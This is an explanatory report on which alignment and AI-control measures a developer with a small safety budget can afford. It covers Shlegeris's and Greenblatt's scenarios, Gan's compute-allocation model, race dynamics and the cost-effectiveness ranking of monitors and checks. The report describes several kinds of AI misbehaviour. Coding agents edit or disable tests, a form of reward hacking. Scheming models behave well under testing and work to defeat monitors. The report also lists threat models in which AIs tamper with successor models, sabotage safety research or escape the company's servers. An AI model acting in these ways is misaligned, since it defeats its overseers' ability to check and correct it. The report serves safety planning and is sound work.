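# Alignment measures on a small safety budget

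## What a small safety budget is and which developers have one

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the limit of current ability. They use most of their computing power and staff time to make models more capable and serve them to customers, and a smaller part to keep the models from doing harm. A developer's safety budget is the computing power and staff time it will devote to preventing harm, plus the delay and lost usefulness it will accept to do so. Some companies have a small safety budget because they are racing competitors or because their leaders do not take the danger seriously.

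What a small safety budget can buy depends on how a model is made and at which stages the developer can still intervene.

### From training to release

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large neural network over a huge body of text and code. The network is in effect a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. After each batch of data, the training program adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the next piece of text a little better. Pretraining a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. A safety measure at this stage has to work through the data, by leaving documents out or adding them. Mistakes are expensive to correct at the source because the developer has to pretrain again.

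The pretrained network can continue any text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the training program rewards results. The model might attempt to fix the same software bug many times. A grader (a test program, another model or a person) scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Most leading models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. The weak point is the grader, which can reward cheating. If a model can pass the test by editing the test file instead of fixing the bug, training will strengthen that habit, which is known as reward hacking. At this stage, a developer can change the tasks, instructions or rewards, or have a second model check the attempts for cheating.

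Developers often use a new model internally before any customer can use it. Much of this use involves agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent that helps with AI research may have access to the developer's code, its computing clusters and the data for the next model. The developer can limit that access, record what the agents do, and check their work before or after it takes effect.

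The last step is release, when the developer offers the model to customers through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Before release, the developer can require the model to pass tests. Afterwards, it can screen requests and answers, but only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer rely on any safeguard outside the model itself.

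### Misalignment and misuse

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or takes actions that its developer did not intend. For example, a coding agent might switch off a failing test, without being asked to, so that its work looks finished. Misuse means that a person uses the system to do harm, such as by persuading a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. The model's only fault in that case may be that it is too compliant. Researchers worry most about scheming, a form of misalignment in which a model covertly pursues unintended goals, behaves well during tests and works to defeat the measures meant to catch it.

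A developer can defend against misalignment by changing how it trains the model, so that the model does not misbehave. It can also assume that training may have failed, and use monitoring and restricted access to limit the harm a misaligned model could do. Researchers call this second approach AI control, and it includes many of the cheaper measures.

A developer's internal use of its models deserves more of a small safety budget than its low public profile suggests. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a long scenario in which governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. An accompanying alignment roadmap ranks what a developer must prevent before it hands AI development over to AIs: first an AI tampering with its successor models, then sabotage of safety research, then an AI gaining political influence, and then escape from the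 company's servers. A filter on customer conversations would catch neither of the first two. Escape ranks only fourth on the reasoning that the leading company holds a vast amount of compute, so a misaligned model gains more by quietly influencing what runs there than by escaping to a small cluster elsewhere.

### Four levels of caution

*Ten people on the inside* (Buck Shlegeris, 2025) describes four regimes in which a developer might handle misalignment. Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control.

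The safety case regime is the most careful one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Shlegeris suggests that a developer in this regime wants roughly less than a 1 percent chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5 percent even if the model tries hard to subvert the safeguards. He considers this a useful hypothetical and thinks competition will probably keep developers from meeting this standard.

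The rushed reasonable developer is the next level down, a company that cares about the risk but is in too much of a hurry to implement measures carefully or err on the side of caution. The rushed unreasonable developer is incompetent at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. In the last regime, existential war, the developer is fighting an enemy, perhaps a hostile nation or AIs that have already escaped. It considers losing to that enemy as bad as an AI takeover, in which AIs seize control from people, so it would accept risks that no other developer should.

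The small budgets in this report belong to the two rushed developers. There is no agreed threshold for a small budget, but Shlegeris offers two reference points. *Buck's Shortform*, a collection of his brief notes, describes a middle case in which developers put "a reasonable amount of effort" into preventing catastrophe, perhaps equivalent to spending 10 percent of their budget on cost-effective measures. For a careless company he sometimes imagines 3 percent of compute, and commenters on his essay thought even that was too optimistic an estimate.

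### Ten people on the inside

The 3 percent figure comes from a scenario about a rushed unreasonable developer. The company talks about AI risk in general terms and occasionally about the risk from human-level AI, but it does not take misalignment very seriously, and scheming perhaps least of all. Ten of its employees do take misalignment seriously. They have no authority over anyone else and little political capital, but the company is as loosely run as a startup, so people willing to do a piece of work can often just do it. Shlegeris says that all the ten can do is make it easier for the company to let them continue than to fire them.

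The ten have little compute, so their measures must use little of it. The measures must also require almost no work from other people, because the company will roll back a technique that makes someone else's workflow harder. The ten can build something as intricate as they like if they alone have to run and maintain it, but anything that touches another team's work has to be very simple. For example, a program that reads agents' logs overnight and reports to the ten could survive, whereas a rule that every engineer must justify each permission an agent receives probably could not. Some of the commenters, drawing on experience with large production systems, doubted that there are many useful measures that the ten could run alone.

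The ten people inside the company have the same three jobs as a responsible developer. They can gather concrete evidence of risk to make the company willing to do more, put safety measures in place, and do alignment research aimed at a model that people could safely hand decisions to. How they should divide their time depends on the competition. If their company is one careless developer among several equals, Shlegeris would have them concentrate on stopping it from causing a catastrophe and leave research for the common good to people at other companies. If it is the clear leader, he suggests that the responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader can adopt over reducing the risk from their own models. In both cases, far more people worried about the risks will be outside the company than inside it, so there is reason to develop low-budget techniques in public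 and in advance.

Shlegeris thought it "pretty plausible" that a clear leader would be this irresponsible, and very likely that, if several developers were about equally advanced, at least some of them would be. A comment under the essay argued that Anthropic would be an exception because many people there would try to implement reasonable safety techniques. These are impressions from early 2025 by people who know the companies, and nobody has surveyed the question. They suggest that at least one major developer will have a very small budget for addressing misalignment, whatever the most careful one does.

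### Plans A to D

Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, includes the ten people in a wider scheme. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) arranges the possible responses by the political will behind them. More political will gives more lead time, which is the time available for safety work before a less careful rival catches up.

| Plan | Who acts | Lead time for safety work |
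|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for focused safety work | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly not interested | None that the company sets aside |

Plan E, below these, means almost no dedicated effort, and the most useful thing left to do under it is to build political will. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, about 45 percent under Plan D and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one forecaster's judgements, and they have changed. In the figures that accompanied *AI 2040*, the estimate for Plan A had risen to about 19 percent, while Plan D was still near 45. The 30-point gap between D and E is the most relevant to a small budget, but the ten employees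 cannot account for all of it, since a company that tolerates such a team probably differs in other ways from one that has none. Still, Greenblatt concluded that effort should go mainly into Plans C and D, so he did not consider a badly funded team hopeless.

Plans C and D can look alike from outside, because in both a company builds very powerful AI in a race. They differ in whether the company's leaders will sacrifice much for safety. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the *AI 2040* scenario calls Plan C "Burn the Lead" and Plan D "Race to ASI" (artificial superintelligence). In the roadmap's version of Plan C, a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals, and its leaders are willing to make very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. The company keeps scaling until its AIs are capable enough to take over AI research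 and safety work. It then pauses and uses most of its remaining lead to make those AIs trustworthy enough to be put in charge.

Plan D has no such pause. The company may keep training stronger models, and the safety team cannot stop it. The team has a little compute, its own hours and whatever useful safety research it can get from the AIs while there is still time. Much of the advice written for Plan C relies on the option to wait, so it may not apply to Plan D. Even under Plan C, according to the roadmap, a misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome. The roadmap presents Plan C as a recommendation and predicts that what happens in practice will be much less reasonable. In July 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that the world was still mostly on the path of Plan D.

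### Rush and lack of concern

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes two situations in which a developer might have a safety budget of 3 percent. The first is that of the rushed reasonable developer, which wants less risk but fears the consequences of delay. It may have a competitor a year behind and believe that it would be disastrous for that competitor to catch up. The second is limited political will, where the developer is not worried about the risk, and safety measures happen because people who are worried have some influence over the company.

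A rushed reasonable developer mainly has to decide whether each measure reduces risk enough to justify the time and money it takes. Management will adopt any measure that does, and it can order other teams to comply. Such a company could run a two-day test before each release, or change the rewards in training, if someone can show that the measure works. It lacks the time to find out for itself, so it would benefit greatly from measurements of how much time and money each measure takes and how well it works.

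An unconcerned developer may refuse measures that a reasonable developer would adopt, even when they require the same resources. Sometimes it allows safety measures up to a fixed budget, and the advocates can then choose among them much as a reasonable developer would. But often the main limit is other people's patience. A measure that uses 2 percent of compute and bothers nobody may last longer than one that uses no compute and interrupts every engineer twice a day. Tests that can block a release are also easily ignored or dropped, since the managers who would have to respect a failed test doubt that the tests are useful. Evidence of misalignment in the company's own models becomes more valuable, because it might enlarge the budget. So do measures that also improve the product, as a reply to *Ten people on the inside* pointed out, giving the example of catching jailbreaks, which are prompts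 that trick a model into ignoring its rules.

Many companies will have a worried chief executive and an indifferent product division, or the reverse, so it makes sense to ask whose consent each measure needs.

### What a measure costs and what there is to buy

The three scarce resources are compute, staff time and delay, and one does not convert smoothly into another.

Compute is the easiest part of a safety budget to count. A measure's overhead is the extra compute it uses, as a percentage of the compute used by the work it covers, so the figure means little unless that work is named. Suppose that internal agents use a fifth of a company's compute, and that a monitor, a program that reads what the agents do and flags suspicious cases, uses an extra 5 percent of the agents' compute. The monitor then uses 1 percent of the company's total, a third of the allowance that Shlegeris imagines.

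Staff time runs out sooner. If the agents complete a million tasks a day and the monitor flags one in a thousand, people have to read a thousand cases a day. At ten minutes each, that is a full day's work for about 21 people, twice the size of the whole team.

The delay from a safety measure ranges from seconds to months. A blocking check must finish before anyone uses the output, so a two-second check at every step adds almost seven minutes to a 200-step task. An after-the-fact check reviews records and adds no waiting, but it can only detect harm that has already happened. A failed test before release may shorten a company's lead by weeks. Some measures also make the model less useful, for example by making it refuse harmless requests, and a developer will count that against them too.

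Shlegeris has said that misalignment risk once seemed to him to need some deep insight, and now looks more like a list of 40 or so measures, none of them very hard, that would together remove much of the problem. He has also become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite for. The candidates fall into six families:

- Cheap classifiers screen everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to a costlier check, an arrangement known as a cascade. The cheapest are activation probes, which read the model's internal numbers while it runs.
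- Monitors read the actions of agents, during training and in the company's internal work, and flag the ones that people should look at.
- Readable reasoning is partly a matter of restraint: the developer avoids training methods that would teach a model to keep its real reasons out of its chain of thought.
- Checks before output takes effect stop or repair bad work. In trusted editing, a weaker but more trusted model corrects what a stronger one has produced.
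- Eval gates are rules that training, internal use or release may go ahead only if the model passes set tests.
- Training-time methods change the model itself, through its data, its instructions or its rewards.

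## How much developers spend on safety and what it competes with

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. It published the estimate on September 17 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which EconoTimes summarizes in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

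Anthropic's estimate counts safety work narrowly. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, the company left out work that advances both capability and safety, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which is a separate pool. The company added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage is a poor guide to total effort. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes another weakness, that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

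Publications are easier to count than compute, but they are weaker evidence of spending on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds that the safety share of Anthropic's publications has fallen steadily, though its author concedes that this may only be because the product side of the company now publishes more.

### A share of research compute and a share of all compute

Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute. Most discussions of small safety budgets, including Shlegeris's 3 percent, concern a share of all the company's compute, which also covers serving customers. Converting between the two requires knowing how much of the total goes to research. Estimates collected by Gan put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and at about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. Within that range, 6 percent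 of research compute is 3 to 4.5 percent of all compute.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) use an invented company to illustrate the disclosure they would like developers to publish. The company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 19 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for safeguard classifiers and 4 percent for other research, such as safety. Most of the rest is idle. The other research takes 4 percent of all compute, or 6 percent of research compute. If the company also counted the classifiers, it could say that it uses 8 percent of its compute for safety.

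Even the smallest of these shares is a lot of money. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. If 3 to 4.5 percent of it goes to safety research, Anthropic spends roughly $1.2 to $1.8 billion a year on that research.

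### Pledges and proposals

In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over four years (Gan). This pledge is separate from the 20 percent overhead of OpenAI's agent monitoring. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year (You). If its stock of compute grew at that rate, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be about 2 percent of the total after two years and under 1 percent after three, even if OpenAI had provided the whole amount at once.

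OpenAI may not have handed over much of the compute it pledged. A commenter under *Ten people on the inside* wrote that the company had "promised and then yanked" the compute from its superalignment effort. That is one person's remark, and no accounts support it. But the pledge set no yearly minimum and no outside check, at least in the terms that Gan reports, so a safety team would have had little basis for holding the company to it.

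Gan also notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That proposal covers money as well as compute, and a wider field than misalignment, so it is not strictly comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent. Still, the different definitions can't explain the whole gap unless the mixed-purpose work that Anthropic left out is several times larger than the work it counted.

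### What ten insiders could get

Shlegeris's figure of 3 percent for ten worried employees at a careless company was originally 1 percent. A commenter under *Ten people on the inside*, evidently Greenblatt, explains that the company might have about 1,000 researchers, so ten would be 1 percent of the headcount. He argued for a higher figure because much of what the ten want would seem reasonable to colleagues who do not share their worries. For example, they could ask for compute to monitor internal use, to train a model that gives forecasts and advice, or to have models do safety research.

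A reply argues for a smaller share. It is apparently by Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, since another commenter credits its main point to "Rohin" and the author mentions experience at Google. He accepts 1 percent as a starting point, then lowers it twice, first because the ten are not a team whose work needs a lot of compute, and again because the company presumably values their work less than its other researchers' work, or those researchers would already be doing it. He ends at perhaps 0.3 percent, or about 1 percent if the ten are unusually well chosen.

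At Anthropic's scale of spending, 3 percent would be $1.2 billion a year, or $120 million for each of the ten. Indifferent managers seem unlikely to approve that much, which is about what Anthropic, a company with a reputation for caution, counted as its own safety research. The lower estimates look more realistic for a careless company. The headcount argument supports a still lower figure, because a share of researchers suggests a share of research compute only, so 1 percent becomes 0.5 to 0.75 percent of the whole. Still, 0.3 percent would be $120 million a year, and Shah, if the attribution is correct, thinks people can do useful safety work with that much.

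### How Gan models the choice

Safety work competes for chips with research that makes models more capable and with serving customers. Gan models a regulator who divides one developer's compute among the three. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. Installed compute doubles every six months during this period.

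The first equation says that every chip has one use:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of compute for capability research, s the share for safety research, and i the share for inference, which means running finished models for customers. At full speed, these shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent of all compute. Safety research therefore starts with about 9 percent of research compute in the model, a larger share than Anthropic gives it in practice.

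The second equation gives the speed of progress:

pace = φ(F) × √(x × K)

K is the company's total compute, and φ(F) is the productivity of research at capability level F. Productivity rises tenfold because better models do research faster. The square root is an elasticity of one half, so extra compute brings diminishing returns. Halving the research share cuts the pace to 71 percent of what it was, but because compute keeps growing, this delays the finish by only about four months, from month 18 to month 22.

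Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers all later danger:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The hazard is the monthly chance that people permanently lose control of AI, given that they haven't already. Its first part, h, is the risk from having a model of a given capability in use, which accumulates each month. The second part, k, is the risk from each increase in capability, regardless of how fast the developer makes it. Knowledge reduces both parts by the same proportion. At the 5 percent share, knowledge grows fast enough to halve the hazard about every eight months.

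More spending on safety speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, because a developer learns something from studying the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of the share spent on safety, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only a fifth.

The regulator tries to minimize the total hazard within two limits. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, a limit that represents a rival about a year behind. Customers may lose only a set amount of service, which in the main case is 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months.

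### Who should give up the compute

Suppose the regulator wants one more percentage point for safety. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays the finish by about 0.11 months, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous step but also adds months of exposure at each level. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm from the extra exposure, so a point taken from research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers.

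Taking compute for safety work from capability research can still do more harm than taking it from customers, because it delays the point when research ends and its half of the compute becomes free. If customers can use all of the freed compute, their share of the company's chips rises from 45 to 95 percent, so they lose a lot with each month of delay. In that case, the compute for extra safety work should come from the customers' share. If the freed chips can't be used to serve customers, delay does little harm and some of the compute should come from research as well. Research should contribute only if customers can use less than 63.5 percent of the company's compute after the research ends.

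That threshold changes easily. When research already takes more than 64 percent of compute, cutting it causes so little delay that the safety compute should come from research regardless. Gan reads Anthropic's stock market filing as showing that at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to paying customers, which leaves at least 73 percent for everything else. Anthropic also states in the filing that demand has historically exceeded available capacity. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at such a company should come from slowing capability work rather than from customers who already get less than they would buy. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

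A bigger sacrifice also shifts the burden toward research, since each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. Once customers would lose more than about 30 percent of their service, taking chips from research does less harm, even if customers could use every freed chip. With a budget as small as 11.5 percent, it hardly matters whether the chips come from research or customers. If the safety spending is well timed, letting the regulator cut research as well lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point.

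### Why early spending is worth more

Timing makes a much larger difference. The three safety policies below reduce service to customers by the same amount, and none delays a capability.

| Policy | Research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Higher safety share throughout | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| High share first, then the minimum | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
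| Share adjusted in twelve stages | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The remainder | 51% |

The earlier a developer learns something about safety, the longer it can use that knowledge to protect against risks. Diverting compute to safety early also takes less away from customers, because the developer has fewer chips then and its models are less useful.

However, "early" here means most of the 18 months. Gan's formula for the arrival dates implies that the two-part policy switches after about 12 months. The first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half takes three, but Gan places three quarters of the danger in the second half. So the advice amounts to doing the safety research before a short and very dangerous final stretch, when it would be too late to learn much.

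The simple two-part policy gets within about a point of the twelve-stage one. This is encouraging because a developer in a hurry could hardly run a finely adjusted schedule.

### What the result depends on

Gan takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and presents the drop to 51 percent with early safety spending as a conditional scenario. Neither number has been estimated from data. If the starting chance is 25 percent, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases the total hazard over the period falls by about half, and the resulting probabilities differ because the starting points do.

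Most of that halving comes from an assumption about how well safety research works. The AI Futures Project judged that a much more careful regime would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match. This implies that one year of safety research at 5 percent of compute removes almost two thirds of all later danger. If that is too optimistic, extra compute for safety reduces the risk much less. If productivity is below about a sixth of the assumed level, the comparison between the two sources also changes, and a point taken from research removes less hazard than one taken from customers.

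One weakness in the case for spending early is the baseline assumption that better AI makes capability research ten times as productive but safety research no more productive. Many plans for a short lead, including the roadmap's version of Plan C, count on capable AIs to do the safety work. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become at least 3.2 times as productive over the period to reverse the advice, and even that might not be enough. A tenfold gain, matching that of capability research, would exceed this minimum. The baseline also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute and not on the number of chips, so waiting until the company has more chips brings no benefit.

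Gan also assumes that the danger ends once the most capable AI is finished, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. When he lets the danger continue, a policy with the same 11.5 percent budget and constant shares leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent, so the predicted fall to 51 percent disappears. The advice about who should pay barely changes.

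Whether compute for safety should come from research or from customers depends more on how much customers lose as their share shrinks. Gan assumes that the value of their service is the square root of its amount. If the value of extra service fell faster than that, research should always contribute, and if it fell more slowly, all the compute should come from customers. He calls the square root a choice about valuation and does not claim to have measured it.

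Gan's model does not cover the smallest budgets, because it keeps the safety share at 5 percent or more. Extending his learning formula below that level gives a rough idea of what they would achieve. Safety knowledge would grow at 89 percent of the full-speed rate with 3 percent of compute, 72 percent with 1 percent, and 62 percent with 0.3 percent. The formula assumes that half of the learning happens without any safety spending, so the first 0.3 percent of compute adds 12 points, slightly more than the step from 3 to 5 percent. If returns to safety spending diminish like this, even a tiny budget is worth pushing for. But the formula is not evidence that they do, and it treats all safety work as equally good.

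### Why a race shrinks the budget

In Gan's model, a regulator can order the developer to spend more on safety, whereas a real developer decides for itself while competing with close rivals. Researchers have modeled such races since at least 2016. In some recent models that Gan cites, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety.

Suppose two companies are equally likely to build the decisive AI first, and whichever does so has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Either company could cut its own risk to 10 percent by moving compute into safety. If only one does this, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 40 percent, and the overall risk falls by only four points, to 16 percent, because its riskier rival now wins more often. If both do it, the overall risk falls to 10 percent and they remain equally likely to win.

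In this example, acting alone makes sense only if a company considers a catastrophe at least two and a half times as bad as losing the race. A worried company might well think so. A company that believes the true risks are a tenth as large would have to consider a catastrophe 25 times as bad as losing. If it also regards a rival's victory as a disaster, it would be even harder to persuade. Competition can therefore leave a developer with a small safety budget even when its leaders would gladly spend more if everyone did.

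An agreement to spend more would help, but each company would need to know that the other was keeping to it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would need a definition of safety research that a company could not stretch to cover its ordinary work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary of capability research too fuzzy to draw exactly and would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else.

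Anthropic currently plans its compute as a single pool, without separate accounts for each kind of work. There is also no agreed minimum of safety compute yet for auditors to enforce. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitor their models and submit to independent audits, but according to Gan it doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety research.

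## How to rank measures by the risk they remove per unit of cost

A developer that can't afford every safety measure can divide the risk each one removes by its cost, and buy those with the highest ratios first. Health services face the same problem when they choose which treatments to fund, and health economists have worked out where this method goes wrong.

### Safety and usefulness

In Redwood Research's model, a developer gives up some of an AI's usefulness in exchange for safety. Better measures provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, while a bigger safety budget means the developer accepts a larger loss. Shlegeris offers three ways to define the two terms in his August 2026 essay for Redwood.

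One option is to define safety as the chance that the developer's own AI does not cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness as the chance that nobody else causes one. Shlegeris calls the corresponding risks action risk and inaction risk. Suppose a measure lowers action risk from 10 to 6 percent, but the delay it causes helps a careless rival and raises inaction risk from 20 to 21 percent. The measure is still worth having, but it would do more harm than good if the delay raised inaction risk to 25 percent.

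Usefulness can also mean effective serial speed, which is the developer's rate of progress relative to what it would be if it ignored action risk. Shlegeris gives the example of a measure that sets the developer back as much as slowing all its compute and labor by 20 percent. At that speed, a year's work takes 15 months. This definition makes it easy to compare how much different measures slow the developer, but the developer still needs a separate estimate of how a slowdown affects the risk.

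Control researchers have used another pair of definitions, in which safety is how well things go if the model is scheming and usefulness is how well they go if it isn't. They simplify this by measuring safety as the chance of catastrophe given a scheming model. If the chance of scheming is 20 percent, a measure that cuts the chance of catastrophe in that case from 50 to 20 percent lowers the overall risk by 6 percentage points. If new evidence reduced the chance of scheming to 2 percent, the same measure would lower it by only 0.6 points. Research on how likely scheming is can therefore change which measures are worth funding, even if it removes no risk by itself. This definition of safety also leaves out honest mistakes, so a measure that prevents only those counts toward usefulness instead.

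### A price for each scarce resource

Compute, staff time and delay need a common unit before anyone can add them up. The ratio is

value for money = R / (c × C + s × S + d × D)

where R is the risk removed, C, S and D are the amounts of compute, staff time and delay that the measure uses, and c, s and d are their prices. The developer can add lost usefulness as a fourth cost.

The table applies the formula to three invented measures. The last four columns give the percentage of the starting risk removed per unit of cost. In the first of these columns, all three prices are 1, and in each of the others, one price is raised to 4.

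| Measure | Risk removed | Compute, staff, delay | Equal prices | Compute scarce | Staff scarce | Delay scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor whose alerts people read | 40% | 2, 5, 0 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Large model that checks each action | 30% | 4, 1, 1 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Test before release | 30% | 1, 2, 2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

If all resources are weighted equally, the release test ranks first and the large model last. If staff time is the scarcest resource, the large model ranks first because it needs the fewest people. If the company can't tolerate delay, the monitor ranks first.

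The right price for a resource depends on what one more unit of it would achieve. *Health care input constraints and cost effectiveness analysis decision rules* (van Baal, Morton and Severens, 2018) shows how to find that price, using the example of a hospital authority that has $2 million for operations but can spend only $1 million of it on staff. A traditional operation costs $10,000, including $8,000 for staff. A robot-assisted one costs $20,000, including $5,000 for staff, and does the patient the same amount of good. The traditional operation therefore does twice as much good per dollar, but if the authority buys only those, it reaches its staff limit after 125 operations with $750,000 unspent. The best plan is about 91 traditional and 55 robot-assisted operations.

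From there, raising the total budget by $100,000 would allow 2.7 more operations, while raising the staff limit by the same amount would allow 9.1. Each dollar of staff spending should therefore carry a surcharge of about $3.33, the ratio of those two gains. With the surcharge, the two kinds of operation both cost about $36,700. Suppose a new robot costs $25,000 per operation but needs only $1,000 of staff time. It is the most expensive of the three before the surcharge, but its adjusted cost is only about $28,300, so the authority should buy it. Similarly, a safety team with spare compute and no spare hours should sometimes choose a more expensive measure that needs little staff time.

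The weight given to delay can also reverse a ranking. In Gan's model, taking safety compute from capability research rather than from customers removes about a third more hazard per unit of lost customer service if delay is given little weight, and about a quarter less if it is given a lot.

The value of each scarce resource changes as the developer adopts measures, because each measure uses some of it up. The developer may also be able to buy more of a scarce resource. *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* (Dakin and Tsiachristas, 2024) works through a hypothetical health budget limited by both money and operating-theatre hours. Spending leftover money on more theatre capacity produced more health than any plan that treated capacity as fixed. A safety team could similarly use spare compute to run a model that sorts alerts, so that people have fewer to read.

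### One-off and recurring costs

A developer pays some costs once and others every time it uses a measure. The essay *safety tax functions* separates problems that are "once-and-done" from those that need continuing investment, and suggests that many are a mixture, in which solving the main problem still leaves a smaller, permanent expense.

Suppose a filter takes 20 days of staff time to build and one day a month to maintain, while reading a sample of logs by hand takes four days a month. The filter starts to save staff time overall after about seven months. But if the company replaces its model every four months and has to rebuild the filter each time, reading by hand always takes less time. A developer with a lead of only a few months should be just as wary of measures that are slow to produce benefits.

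A measure's recurring cost depends on how much of the work it covers. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a developer could afford very expensive precautions if it used them only for the few tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If 0.1 percent of actions used agents that cost 100 times as much, the total cost would rise by only about 10 percent. The developer could also redesign its work so that dangerous steps pass through a few closely guarded agents, much as businesses let only a few employees use the bank account.

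Finding the right 0.1 percent is difficult. If sorting misses 30 percent of the dangerous actions, even a perfect check on the rest can stop at most 70 percent. A scheming model would also have reason to do its damage in tasks that look routine. Restricting what agents can access seems a safer way to concentrate spending than guessing which of their actions matter.

### When the best ratios make a worse package

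For example, a developer might have a starting risk of 10 percent and a budget of 5 units. Measure A removes 50 percent of the risk for 1 unit, B removes 60 percent for 4 units, and C removes 30 percent for 1.5 units. Used alone, A removes 5 percentage points of risk per unit of cost, C removes 2, and B removes 1.5.

If we buy measures in order of risk removed per unit of cost, we buy A and then C, for a total of 2.5 units. The remaining 2.5 units are not enough for B. If the measures fail independently, A leaves half of the risk and C leaves 70 percent of that half, so the final risk is 3.5 percent. But A and B together cost exactly the 5 units available and leave a risk of only 2 percent.

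The table compares the affordable packages, first with independent failures and then on the assumption that B catches everything A catches.

| Package | Cost | Risk left if failures are independent | Risk left if B catches everything A catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| B | 4 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| A and C | 2.5 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| A and B | 5 | 2.0% | 4.0% |

In the last column, A adds nothing to B, and A and C become the better choice at half the price. The measures and their individual ratios are the same in both cases. The result changes because B catches 60 percent of what A misses if their failures are independent, but only 20 percent if B catches everything A does.

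When failures are independent, the ranking goes wrong mainly because the developer must run B on all of the work or none of it. If the developer could run B on part of the work, the leftover 2.5 units would cover five eighths of the cases. A, C and partial B would then leave about 2.2 percent, which is nearly as good as A and B.

Dakin and Tsiachristas found the same effect in their example of 23 treatments. When treatments could be adopted in part, ratios with a higher price on theatre time led to the best possible plan. When each treatment had to be adopted in full or not at all, the same ratios left £87 million unspent and produced 1.6 percent less health than the best combination. The loss was small because many of the treatments were small. A safety team that can afford only two or three measures could lose much more. But it can also compare whole packages, because ten candidate measures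 make only 1,024 combinations, most of which will be over budget.

Ratios are still useful for a first sort. *Some reflections on the use of inappropriate comparators in CEA* describes the "critical ratio", the ratio of the least cost-effective item that the budget covers. A new proposal with a worse ratio probably doesn't deserve funding unless it fills a gap that the other measures leave.

### How much measures overlap

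Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured overlap between checks on the actions of AI agents. Of the 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, a set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4 percent, and an AI model acting as a judge missed 10.5 percent. Together they missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their failures were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5 percent missed 5.2 percent together, compared with the 1.1 percent expected from independent failures.

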